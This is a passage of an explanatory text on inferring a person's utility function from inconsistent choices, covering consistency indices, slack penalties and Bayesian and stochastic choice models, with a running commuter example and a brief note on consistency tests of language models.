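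Values outside these ranges do no better, so her index is 7/8. This requires b to be greater than w, which rules out the trivial utility function. The search is easy here because there is only one unknown. He and Hu (2026) note in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* that computing the index for purchases is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They offer a more compact formulation, in which the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of purchases rather than its square.

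A score of 7/8 is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems. If she had chosen by tossing a fair coin every morning, the best-fitting m would have explained an average of 5.8 of her eight choices, and at least seven of them about 23 percent of the time. Any consistency score needs to be compared with the scores that random choices would produce.

The Houtman–Maks index treats all mistakes as equally bad. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposes a swaps index that depends on how far down the ranking each choice was. For a given ranking, the penalty for a choice is the number of available options that rank above it. The index is the lowest average penalty across all rankings, and the ranking with that penalty is the estimate of the person's preferences.

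When there are only two options, as on the commuter's eight mornings, each mistake counts as one swap. Her swaps index is therefore 1/8, provided we consider only rankings that fit an expected-utility function. If any ranking were allowed, she could rank the bus above the train at 0.8 but below it at 0.7, and there would be no contradiction. The indices can differ when the tram is also an option. Suppose m is 0.55 and p is 0.9, so that the train is worth 0.9, the tram 0.775 and the bus 0.55. Taking the tram then counts as one swap and taking the bus as two, but the Houtman–Maks index counts each as one mistake.

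This can change the inferred ranking. Suppose someone's true order is tea, coffee, water. Offered all three drinks, she takes tea ten times and coffee twice. Offered only coffee and water, she takes coffee twice and water three times. The true order leaves five choices unexplained, while the order tea, water, coffee leaves four, so the Houtman–Maks method puts water above coffee. But under that order, each choice of coffee from all three drinks counts as two swaps, because tea and water both rank above it. That order needs six swaps in total and the true order needs five, so the swaps method picks the true order.

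Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the true order always minimises the number of swaps if, for any two options, the better one was chosen at least as often as the worse one across all the choices where both were available. Several common models of random error satisfy this condition, but it can fail if people overlook good options, as the shopper did with the cheaper peanuts. Lu and Netzer extend the index to ordinary consumer purchases and find that it needs a similar condition there, which some models of interest violate. Whether the swaps index gives the right answer therefore depends on what the errors are like, even though it appears to assume nothing about them.

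Researchers have also applied these measures to language models. In a 2023 study that Andrews reviews, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Afriat's index averaged more than 0.997 in every area, higher than for human subjects in comparable experiments. But Andrews points out that the study used few budgets and only two goods, and richer tests might find more violations. Wen (2025) found that asking a model to play a role, such as a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. A high score also does not show that a model's preferences are good, since a model can pursue a bad objective with perfect consistency.

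### Putting a price on mistakes

Deletion removes a choice completely, however small or large the mistake. A slack variable measures the size of the mistake instead. For the commuter, we add a slack ξ, which can't be negative, to each inequality:

Bus at p: m ≥ p − ξ

Train at p: p ≥ m − ξ

The smallest ξ that works is the expected utility she gave up by not taking the better option. If m is 0.55, only the bus ride at 0.8 needs slack, in the amount of 0.25. If m is 0.7, the bus ride at 0.8 and the train ride at 0.6 need 0.1 each. The observer picks the m with the lowest penalty, so the result depends on how the penalty for one large mistake compares with the penalty for two small ones.

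| What the observer minimises | Inferred m | Mistakes this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of choices that need slack | 0.5 to 0.6 | One, costing 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Total slack | 0.6 to 0.7 | One or two, costing 0.2 in total |
| Total squared slack | 0.7 | Two, costing 0.1 each |
| Largest slack | 0.7 | Two, costing 0.1 each |

Counting mistakes makes sense if she occasionally gets on the wrong vehicle without thinking, because such a mistake could be any size. If she instead compares the options slightly inaccurately every morning, small mistakes would be common and large ones rare, so squaring their sizes makes sense.

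The observer can also give some choices more weight than others. Minimising total slack gives m = 0.8 if the seventh morning counts three times as much as each of the others, and m = 0.6 if it counts half as much. Giving recent choices more weight is similar to deleting the oldest ones, but less drastic because the old choices still count.

Maximum-margin methods allow slack but also require the chosen option's utility to exceed the alternatives' by a set margin. Without a fixed scale or a required margin, a utility function that rates every option equally would minimise total slack, since it needs none. The size of the margin also affects the answer. If each of the commuter's choices must meet a margin of 0.1, with b and w still fixed, minimising total slack gives exactly 0.6 instead of a range from 0.6 to 0.7.

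Snow and Krishnamurthy use a similar idea for their radar network. They look for the smallest allowance r that, when added to each of Afriat's inequalities, lets the noisy signals satisfy them all. For the shopper with the apples and loaves, r is £1. With that allowance, her two baskets have equal utility, but she still values money, so the result isn't trivial. Deleting one of her two weeks would instead make one basket strictly better than the other.

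The smallest allowance fits the observed signals as closely as possible, but those signals may be wrong. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore also choose utilities that perform well in the worst case over all datasets within a set distance of the observed one. In 100 simulations, this reduced the worst-case error from 0.90 to 0.46 but raised the average error from 0.063 to 0.069. The analyst still has to decide how far the recorded signals might be from the truth.

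Penalties correspond directly to relative probabilities, because minimising a sum of penalties is the same as maximising a product of terms exp(−penalty), one for each choice. If every mistake carries a penalty of 3, each one multiplies the product by e⁻³, or about 0.05, as if the wrong option were one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as the right one, regardless of the slack. If the penalty is instead 10 times the slack, a mistake with a slack of 0.3 has the same relative weight of 0.05, but one with a slack of 0.1 has a weight of 0.37.

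The weights for the bus and the train don't add up to one, so they must be rescaled to become probabilities. Rescaling turns the fixed penalty into a model in which every mistake is equally likely, and the proportional penalty into Boltzmann rationality with a rationality parameter of 10.

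## How did Nielsen and Jensen treat contradictory choices as random deviations?

In 2004, Nielsen and Jensen proposed interpreting inconsistent behaviour as random deviations from an underlying true utility function. An observer can then keep every choice, mistakes included, and assess how probable the whole record is under each candidate utility function, without deciding which choices to delete. Researchers at Stanford had already developed much of the framework by assigning probabilities to utility functions and updating them from observed choices, but they assumed that every choice was optimal.

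### Putting probabilities on utilities

Decision analysts usually learn utilities through interviews, which are slow and tiring. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) use prenatal testing as their main example. Each outcome specifies which test a woman had, whether the fetus had Down's syndrome, whether she lost or ended the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. This gives 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, and several told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers became much more likely after the first few questions.

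Chajewska and Koller's solution was to use what other people had said. They assumed that the population contains several types of people, and that utilities within each type follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A person's answers are her true utilities plus random noise, which is also Gaussian. For a commuter who tells an interviewer that her m is a, the most probable true value is the m that minimises

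(m − a)²/2σ² + (m − μ)²/2τ²

Here σ is the typical error in an answer, μ is the average m among commuters of her type, and τ is the typical difference between one such commuter's m and that average. Suppose the average is 0.5 and she answers 0.7. If σ and τ are equal, the estimate is 0.6. If σ is half of τ, her answer gets more weight and the estimate is 0.66.

In simulations, estimates that drew on the population were more accurate than estimates from the answers alone. But the analyst has to learn about the population first, which can take a lot of data. Chajewska and Koller used interviews with 51 women about 22 outcomes, and their best models had three types. They caution that the dataset is too small to reveal the true structure, and their simulations suggest the same. In simulations with two types, samples of 10 to 100 people always produced the same pair of structures, regardless of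 the true ones. Getting the structure right or nearly right took 1,000 to 5,000 people.

### Conditioning on observed choices

Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit's *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (2001) infers a utility function from behaviour instead of interviews. According to Hansen and colleagues, the method assumes a rational decision-maker and turns each observed choice into linear inequalities. A prior over utility functions then helps to pick a probable one among those that satisfy the inequalities. The method also assumes that the decision-maker isn't using a similar algorithm to learn about the observer, because each could then keep predicting the other's predictions forever. Lei's *Learning Influence Diagram Utility Function* (2020) applies the same approach to influence diagrams.

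The prior matters most when there are few choices. Suppose an observer has seen the commuter take the bus at p = 0.3 and the train at p = 0.9, so that m lies between 0.3 and 0.9. If most commuters have an m close to 0.4, then 0.4 is a better guess for her than 0.6, the middle of the range.

Every choice has a likelihood of 1 or 0 if the decision-maker is a perfect maximiser, so Bayes' rule becomes:

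P(m | choices) ∝ P(m) × I₁(m) × I₂(m) × … × Iₙ(m)

Here Iₜ(m) is the likelihood of choice t. Researchers still use such likelihoods. In an introductory example in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a robot starts with a prior over utility curves for options numbered from 1 to 9. It then learns that a person prefers option 6.5 to option 3.5 and keeps only the curves that are higher at 6.5. If the person later chose 3.5 over 6.5, no curve would be left.

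### Why one contradiction leaves no posterior

If the prior on m is uniform from 0 to 1, the posterior after the commuter's first six choices is uniform from 0.5 to 0.6. Her bus ride on the seventh morning has a likelihood of zero throughout that range, and every value outside it already has a probability of zero. No rescaling can then make the posterior add up to one. More data won't help, because multiplying zero by further likelihoods still gives zero, however many consistent choices follow.

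*Probabilistic models of behavior* explains the same problem to economists. If a single choice departs from a deterministic model, the likelihood is zero and there is no posterior to compute. Bayesian analysis of real choices therefore requires a probabilistic model of how people choose.

The trivial utility function, b = m = w, can become a candidate again if the observer leaves the three utilities free. It makes every choice optimal, so its likelihood under this rule is always 1. A smooth prior over the utilities gives this exact equality zero probability, so the posterior fails as before. But if the prior includes a one-in-a-million chance that the commuter is completely indifferent, the observer becomes certain of indifference after the seventh morning, because every other candidate then has zero probability.

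### The deviation assumption

Nielsen and Jensen worked with influence diagrams in which the analyst knows the probabilities but not the utilities. Their later survey, *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013), illustrates such a problem with a poker game. Each player puts €1 into the pot and changes cards twice. The opponent then pays another €1 to stay in. The player must either fold or pay €1 to compare hands, and the better hand takes the €4 pot.

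This last decision has the same form as the commuter's. Folding gives a certain, middling outcome, and calling is a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing the comparison is worth 0. Folding is then worth 0.25 to a player who cares only about expected winnings, because it leaves them €1 better off than losing, while winning leaves them €4 better off. Such a player should call whenever the chance of winning is above 25 percent. A player who folds with a 30 percent chance of winning and calls with a 20 percent chance contradicts themselves, whatever value they put on folding.

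To solve the diagram, the analyst starts with the last decision and finds the best option for each situation. They then replace the decision with a chance node, whose table gives the best option a probability of 1 and the others 0. They repeat this for the decision before it, and so on back to the first. Deviations can be represented simply by replacing the 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1.

This change also affects the earlier decisions. With an 80 percent chance of winning, calling is worth €2.20 more than folding on average. If the player has a 10 percent chance of folding by mistake, reaching that position is worth only €1.98 more than folding. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to assume that players allow for their own future mistakes when they choose which cards to change. The diagram also assumes that players remember everything they have seen. Someone who forgets how many cards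 the opponent changed may seem to make random mistakes, even if they choose sensibly given what they remember.

The abstract of Nielsen and Jensen's paper describes two algorithms that treat contradictory choices as random deviations. The first learns from a batch of observations, and the second adapts as observations arrive, which suits a decision-maker whose preferences change. In their experiments, both algorithms were tractable and converged towards the true utility function "for even very small sets of observations". We can measure this convergence only if we already know the true utilities, so the result is evidence that the algorithms can recover a utility function, but not that real people's contradictions are random.

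According to LessWrong's *utility extraction* entry, Nielsen and Jensen were the first to describe two algorithms that can handle inconsistent behaviour. However, *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model*, published in 1984, had already proposed a method for people with contradictory preferences. The method relates the probability of choosing one option over another to a weighted sum of their attributes, and picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Nielsen and Jensen added a treatment of inconsistency for influence diagrams, where the standard learning methods still assumed that some utility function explained all the observed behaviour.

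### A 10 percent chance of deviating

The commuter's record can illustrate the deviation assumption, although the calculation here is not Nielsen and Jensen's algorithm. Suppose she picks the better option with probability 0.9 each morning and the worse one with probability 0.1, independently of what she did on other mornings. We set b = 1 and w = 0 again. If a value of m makes k of her eight choices deviations, the probability of her record is

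0.9⁸⁻ᵏ × 0.1ᵏ

Each additional deviation makes the record nine times less probable. With a uniform prior on m from 0 to 1, the results are:

| m | Deviations | Probability of her eight choices | Posterior probability of this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 5 | 0.0007% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 4.8% | 72.9% |
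| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2 | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 3 | 0.06% | 0.9% |

About 73 percent of the posterior lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the range that deleting the seventh choice would give. But the observer has kept every choice, and the other ranges still have some probability. The bus ride at 0.8 has a 91 percent chance of being a deviation, compared with 18 percent for the train ride at 0.6 and 10 percent for the train ride at 0.7. If she keeps taking the bus at 0.8, these probabilities will shift.

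The posterior is also enough to give advice. The average value of m is 0.58. Since the bus is worth m, its expected utility to an adviser who is unsure about m is also 0.58, so the adviser should recommend the train whenever p is above 0.58.

The trivial utility function does badly on this test. If all three outcomes are equally good, the natural assumption is that she chooses by tossing a coin. Her eight choices then have a probability of 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for an m of 0.55. Under the older rule, the trivial function could count both the bus and the train as optimal, so either choice fit it perfectly. Here the probabilities of bus and train must add up to one, so a utility function that allows every choice can't assign a high probability to any of them.

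The observer had to supply the 10 percent chance of a deviation. If the chance is 1 percent, the range from 0.5 to 0.6 gets 97 percent of the posterior, and if it is 20 percent, the range gets 51 percent. For any chance above zero and below one half, this range is more probable than any other of the same width. Its share approaches 100 percent as the chance approaches zero. At exactly zero there is no posterior, but even a tiny chance of a deviation is enough to avoid this.

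If deviations are rare and independent, a few repeated choices can settle a question. Suppose the commuter faces p = 0.7 on ten mornings and takes the train on nine of them. Each train ride multiplies the odds that m is below 0.7 by nine, and the one bus ride divides them by nine. Together, the ten choices multiply the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million. This helps explain how an algorithm could get close to the true utilities from a few observations, but such a large factor depends on the mistakes being independent.

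### When preferences change

The calculation gives the first morning as much weight as the eighth, which suits only a commuter with stable preferences.

One simple way to adapt, again only as an illustration, is to give older choices less weight. If each choice loses a tenth of its weight every day, the range from 0.5 to 0.6 has 54 percent of the posterior probability after the eighth morning, and the range from 0.8 to 0.9 has 13 percent instead of 8. If each choice loses half its weight every day, the higher range becomes more probable than the lower one, at 17 percent compared with 13. The two ranges are equally probable when the daily loss is about 38 percent.

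When evidence fades faster, the observer notices a real change sooner, but a single slip also moves the estimate further. If the weight of evidence halves every day, the observer never has much more than two days' worth, so no range of m can become very probable.

### Are the deviations mistakes?

A longstanding objection to this approach is that removing contradictions doesn't separate what people value from the limits of their rationality. Mistaken beliefs, for example, can lead to the same choices as different utilities without producing any contradictions. If the commuter always thinks the train's chance of running well is 0.1 lower than the posted figure, and her true m is 0.45, she will choose exactly as if she believed the posted figure and had an m of 0.55. More data will therefore only make the observer more confident in the wrong value of m.

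Chajewska and Koller's interviews contain an example of a difference that random noise can't explain. The women gave their utilities using two methods, the visual analogue scale and the standard gamble. On the scale, people mark how good an outcome is. The standard gamble asks what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would make a gamble as good as the outcome in question. These methods are known to produce very different utilities, so Chajewska and Koller analysed the two sets of answers separately. If they had pooled the answers and treated the gap as noise, the estimates would have fallen between the two. Interviewing more women would have made the averages more precise without showing which method, if either, was closer to the truth.

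The deviation assumption does account for one limit on rationality, the tendency to slip at random. An observer can also test it. Suppose the commuter deviates ten times over a longer record in which the bus and the train are each the better option equally often. If deviations are random, all ten would be in the same direction only once in 512 such records. Ten unnecessary bus rides and no unnecessary train rides would therefore be good evidence that the deviations are not random.

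The test can't show what that something is. She might underrate the train, or she might enjoy an aspect of the bus ride that the observer's model leaves out. *Probabilistic models of behavior* gives the second possibility as a reason for using probabilistic models, since people may be maximising a utility function that the analyst's version only approximates. Recommending the train to her would correct a mistake if she underrates it, but would overrule a real preference if she enjoys the bus.

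## Does the kind of random deviation change the inferred utility?

The posterior favoured an m between 0.5 and 0.6 under the assumption that the commuter is as likely to make a serious mistake as a minor one. If we assume instead that she makes minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely, the best estimate of m rises to about 0.65. On a morning when p is 0.62, an adviser would then recommend the bus instead of the train.

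### Three models of a single choice

A constant-error model gives every mistake the same probability, ε. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, compared theories of risky choice in this way across 23 sets of experimental data. For the commuter,

P(bus at p) = 1 − ε if m > p, and ε if m < p.

An additive-noise model adds a random amount to the value of each option, and the decision-maker picks whichever total is higher. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, and John Hey and Chris Orme applied one to choices between gambles in 1994. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, only the difference in expected utility matters:

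P(bus at p) = F(m − p)

Here F is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The choice is close to a coin toss when the bus and the train are almost equally good, and mistakes are rare when one is far better.

A random-preference model has no mistakes at all. The decision-maker's utility function varies from one choice to the next, and each choice is optimal for the function of the moment. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed this approach for risky choice in 1995. If M is the value that the commuter puts on the bus ride on a given morning, then

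P(bus at p) = P(M > p)

and the observer has to infer the distribution of M instead of a single m.

Mistakes might have a constant probability because people are absent-minded. In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) discuss another possible reason, from Shugan's 1980 theory of the cost of thinking. In that theory, people keep comparing two options until the probability of choosing wrongly falls below some limit, so hard comparisons take longer than easy ones but end in a mistake about equally often. Carbone and Hey object that anyone who knew how many comparisons to make would already know the difference in utility, and so would know which option was better. This objection is good if people fix the number of comparisons in advance, but weaker if they stop when they feel sure enough.

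### Where the logit formula comes from

The most common additive-noise model is the logit, which gives Boltzmann rationality for a single choice. It follows from assuming that the noise on each option is independent and has a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme-value distribution because it approximates the largest of many independent draws. With β setting how concentrated the noise is, the probability that the noise e on an option is at most x is

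P(e ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

A change of variable makes the rest of the derivation short. If an option has value V and noise e, define its waiting time as T = exp(−β(V + e)). A higher total value means a shorter wait, so picking the option with the highest total is the same as picking the one with the shortest wait. Substituting T into the Gumbel formula gives

P(T > t) = exp(−t × exp(βV)).

This is the distribution of the wait for an event that occurs at a constant rate, in this case exp(βV). When several such events are possible, the probability that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. So the probability of choosing option i is

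P(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / (exp(βV₁) + exp(βV₂) + … + exp(βVₙ)).

For the bus and the train, this simplifies to

P(bus at p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m − p))).

When β is 10, the commuter chooses the worse option 38 percent of the time if its utility is lower by 0.05, 18 percent if it is lower by 0.15, and 8 percent if it is lower by 0.25. Normally distributed noise gives a similar model, the probit, which has no such simple formula.

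Rawat and Rust explain that economists often interpret the noise as factors that the decision-maker sees but the analyst does not. The formula stays the same under this interpretation.

People seem to reason in a similar way when they work out what others like. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed participants 47 choices between bundles of items and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for one particular item. Taking one sweet over any of four others is strong evidence of liking it, but taking four sweets, including that one, over a single different sweet is very weak evidence, since almost anyone would do the same. The predictions of a model that combined the logit formula with Bayes' rule agreed with the participants' rankings. In another experiment, participants did not expect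 the people they watched to be perfect maximisers.

### What each model infers about the commuter

Carbone and Hey show that, under a constant-error model, the best-fitting m is the one that leaves the fewest choices unexplained. The Houtman–Maks index selects the same m. For the commuter, any m between 0.5 and 0.6 leaves one of her eight choices unexplained, so the best-fitting ε is 1/8. The probability of her record is then (7/8)⁷ × 1/8, or about 0.049.

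The logit model with β = 10 fits best when m is about 0.65, which gives her record a probability of 0.029. When m is 0.55, the probability is only 0.017. The difference comes mostly from the seventh morning, when she took the bus although p was 0.8. If m is 0.55, she loses 0.25 by this mistake, and its probability is 8 percent. If m is 0.65, she loses 0.15, and the probability is 18 percent. Her train ride when p was 0.6 then also becomes a mistake, but a small one with a probability of 38 percent.

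| Model | Best-fitting m | Probability of her eight choices |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error, ε fitted at 1/8 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.049 |
| Logit, β set to 10 | 0.65 | 0.029 |
| Logit, β fitted at 8 | 0.66 | 0.031 |
| Trivial utility (a coin toss) | None | 0.004 |

The form of the noise matters more here than the amount. Any constant error rate below one half puts the best m between 0.5 and 0.6, and any β of 8 or more puts it between 0.65 and 0.66. An observer who assumes the wrong form could therefore get m wrong even after estimating the amount of noise carefully.

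If β is fixed, the logit estimate of m depends only on how many of the eight mornings the commuter took the bus, not on which ones, because the best m makes the expected number of bus rides equal the actual number. A perfectly consistent commuter who took the bus at 0.2 to 0.6 and the train at 0.7 to 0.9 would get the same m of 0.65. The contradiction in the real record only makes the model fit worse, giving that record a probability of 0.029, compared with 0.21 for the consistent one. If the observer also estimates β, the contradiction lowers that estimate.

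A random-preference model can give exactly the same choice probabilities as the logit. If M follows a logistic distribution (a bell shape with slightly heavy tails) centred on 0.65 and of the right width, then P(M > p) equals the logit probability for every p, so we could not tell the two models apart however many mornings like these we observed.

Eight choices are also too few to show that the constant-error model is better than the logit. Carbone and Hey compare models using Akaike's criterion, which subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each number the analyst fits to the data. The constant-error model and the logit each have two such numbers, and the coin toss has none. The constant-error model scores −5.0, and the logit and the coin toss both score −5.5. By this standard, her choices are only weak evidence that she has preferences at all.

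### Choices that separate the models

Different choices would be more informative. Suppose two trains leave at the same time, one with a 0.8 chance of running well and one with a 0.7 chance. The first train dominates the second, because it is better for anyone who wants the train to run well. Under a random-preference model, the commuter never takes the worse train, since every utility function she might have that morning ranks it lower. But under the logit model with β = 10, she takes it 27 percent of the time, because the noise affects each train separately.

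Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a strike stops all transport, leaving her with the worst outcome whether she planned to take the bus or the train. The expected utility of the bus is then m/2 and that of the train is p/2, so a mistake loses half as much expected utility as usual. This makes her mistakes more common under the logit model but not under the others.

The table gives the probability of each mistake if m is 0.65. For the random-preference model, M varies around 0.65 as described above.

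| Mistake | Cost | Constant error | Logit | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train at 0.6 instead of the bus | 0.05 | 12.5% | 38% | 38% |
| Bus instead of the train at 0.8 | 0.15 | 12.5% | 18% | 18% |
| The same, with a possible strike | 0.075 | 12.5% | 32% | 18% |
| Train at 0.7 instead of the train at 0.8 | 0.1 | 12.5% | 27% | 0% |

### How people deviate in experiments

The simplest test is to ask the same question twice. When experimenters offer people the same pair of gambles twice within a short time, 15 to 30 percent of the answers commonly change. Under a constant-error model with stable preferences, an answer changes when exactly one of the two is a mistake, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Switching rates of 15 to 30 percent therefore correspond to error rates of about 8 to 18 percent, a range that includes the commuter's 1/8.

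The same model wrongly implies that every question should have the same switching rate. Carbone and Hey note that numerous experiments have found more errors on some kinds of question than on others. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, therefore let each question have its own error rate, which they estimated from how often people reversed their answers to it. They did this to distinguish people who really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A from people who only seem to because they made a mistake. The method assumes nothing about how errors depend on utility, but it needs repeated questions, and the commuter never faced the same p twice.

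Carbone and Hey compared constant errors with normally distributed additive noise, using data that Hey and Orme had collected. In that experiment, 80 people each answered the same 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two occasions several days apart. The questions came in a different order the second time, with left and right swapped. On each occasion the experimenters picked one question at random and played out the gamble the person had chosen for real money. Carbone and Hey fitted nine theories of preference to each person's answers, once with each kind of error. The table shows how many of the 80 people each kind of error fitted better, using the answers from both occasions.

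| Theory of preference | Constant error | Additive noise |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected money | 52 | 28 |
| Maximise expected utility | 34 | 46 |
| Regret theory | 17 | 63 |
| Rank-dependent utility, which distorts probabilities (one version) | 48 | 32 |

The choice of error model depends on the preference theory. For expected utility, additive noise fits slightly more people. The table's version of rank-dependent utility, combined with constant errors, ranked first most often, for 25 of the 80 people. These figures may understate how well constant errors fit, because fitting a constant-error model requires a search that may miss the best answer.

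The kind of error that fit best differed between people. Carbone and Hey ranked all 18 combinations for each of the 80 people and checked whether one kind of error was consistently near the top. They found a statistically significant pattern for 53 people, when chance alone would produce about four. Additive noise did better for 32 of the 53 and constant error for 21. An observer who assumes the same kind of error for everyone will therefore get some people's utilities wrong, even if the assumption is right on average.

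However, Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, also tested random preferences, had participants answer each problem twice, and found that the constant-error model generally performed poorly. The additive-noise model predicted more choices of dominated options than people made. The random-preference model predicted none, so it couldn't explain the few that occurred. Some other patterns in the answers contradicted all three models when combined with expected utility. Many economists account for the dominated choices by adding a small constant chance of error to a random-preference model, so that the commuter usually follows her preference of the moment but occasionally boards the wrong train by mistake.

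Dominated choices aren't always rare. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered people these two gambles:

| | Probability of each prize |
|---|---|
| Gamble A | 5% for $6, 3% for $91, 92% for $99 |
| Gamble B | 2% for $6, 3% for $8, 95% for $99 |

Gamble B is better. We can turn A into B by moving 3 percentage points of probability from $91 to $99 and another 3 from $6 to $8, which adds 30 cents to the average prize. But most people chose A. None of the three models can explain this if people prefer more money to less. Constant errors and additive noise both make people less likely to choose the worse gamble than the better one, and random preferences rule out choosing the worse gamble at all. Loomes and Sugden probably saw so few dominated choices because dominance was easier to spot in their problems. If so, the chance of a mistake depends on how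 the options look as well as on how much worse the chosen option is.

### Can noise imitate a violation of expected utility?

The possible strike has a counterpart in a well-known set of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, which lead many people to violate expected utility. In one version, people first choose between a sure payment and a risky gamble with a larger prize. They then choose again after the chance of winning has been cut for both options, for example to a quarter of what it was. Someone who maximizes expected utility would choose the same option both times, because dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger. Many people instead choose the sure payment the first time and the larger prize the second time, which is called the common ratio effect.

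Additive noise can produce this pattern in someone who maximises expected utility apart from the noise. If m is 0.65 and p is 0.5, the logit model with β = 10 predicts that the commuter takes the bus 82 percent of the time, but only 68 percent when there is a 50 percent chance of a strike. An observer who expected the two frequencies to be equal would wrongly conclude that she violates expected utility. Under constant errors or random preferences, the frequencies would be equal, so the observer would be right to treat a difference as a violation.

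Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, question whether independent additive noise is a sensible version of expected utility. Because the noise is added to each gamble separately, the decision-maker's ranking of gambles at any given moment almost certainly isn't one that an expected-utility function could produce. The separate noise is also why the commuter sometimes prefers the worse of two trains. Neither problem arises in a random-preference model where every possible function is an expected-utility function.

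They recommend a test that gives the right answer under both kinds of noise. It counts a violation only if people choose the sure payment more than half the time in one problem and less than half the time in the other. The commuter's choices don't count as a violation, since 82 and 68 percent are both above half. An earlier survey had found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78 percent of 143 experiments. Under the stricter test, 41 percent of those experiments show the effect and 7 percent show its reverse, so noise alone doesn't seem to explain the paradox.

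The question is still open because the result also depends on which gambles the experimenters chose. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) asked people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that such valuation tests can be biased, and that for one of them almost any average valuation is compatible with expected utility under additive noise. But when they applied their own test to the choice data from the 2024 study, they found the effect in only 10 percent of cases and its reverse in another 10 percent. They attribute the low rate to the study's wide range of gambles, since earlier experiments had mostly used a narrower one.

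### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

Additive noise causes a different problem when the observer wants to measure how much someone dislikes risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2018, show that a more risk-averse person may then be predicted to gamble more. Their main example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of $1 and a 10 percent chance of $60. They use a standard utility function for money:

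u(x) = x^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω)

ω measures risk aversion. It is zero for someone who cares only about the average prize, and when it is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of x. People with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and those with a higher ω prefer the $5. The table shows how often people with different values of ω would gamble under a logit model with β = 1 and under a random-preference model in which ω follows a logistic distribution around its usual value.

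| ω | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Chance of gambling, logit | Chance of gambling, random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% | 36% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 23% | 31% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | $1.05 | 39% | 6% |

Under the logit model, the chance of gambling falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises. Someone with an ω of 2 values the gamble at only $1.11, but the model predicts they will give up a sure $5 for it a third of the time. For someone who values it at $1.93, the predicted rate of this mistake is only 22 percent.

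This happens because ω changes the scale of utility as well as its shape. When ω is 0.75, the utilities of $5 and $1 differ by 1.98, but when ω is 2 they differ by only 0.8. The noise stays the same size, so it has more influence on choices when ω is 2. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so the smaller scale is not evidence about the person's preferences, but in an additive-noise model smaller utility differences have the same effect as weaker preferences.

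Random preferences avoid the problem because they use the utility function only to rank the options. A person gambles whenever their ω at that moment is below 0.19, which happens less often the higher their usual ω is. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change this. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the result holds for any pair of options that the parameter puts in order. They also prove that, with this utility function, independent additive noise causes the problem for every such pair of gambles.

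The problem doesn't arise for the commuter either, even under the logit model. The bus is the safe option, so a higher m makes her more risk-averse, and it always makes her more likely to take the bus because b = 1 and w = 0 fix the scale in advance. For gambles in general, the economist Nathaniel Wilcox similarly suggested measuring utility differences relative to the best and worst prizes on offer. This works when all the gambles involve the same three prizes, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail when there are more.

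Because part of the logit column rises, one gambling frequency can fit two very different people. Someone who gambles 23 percent of the time could have an ω of 0.57 or 1. If β is fixed at 1, no ω predicts gambling less than about 22 percent of the time, so someone who almost never gambles gets an estimate near 0.75, however risk-averse they are. The model should therefore tend to underestimate strong risk aversion. Consistent with this, Apesteguia and Ballester's estimates from experimental data on 253 people were lower with additive noise than with random preferences. The estimated ω was 0.66 versus 0.75 for the whole group, and 1.46 versus 1.87 for the most risk-averse participants. The true values are unknown, so these gaps show that the choice of model matters, but not which estimate is closer to the truth.

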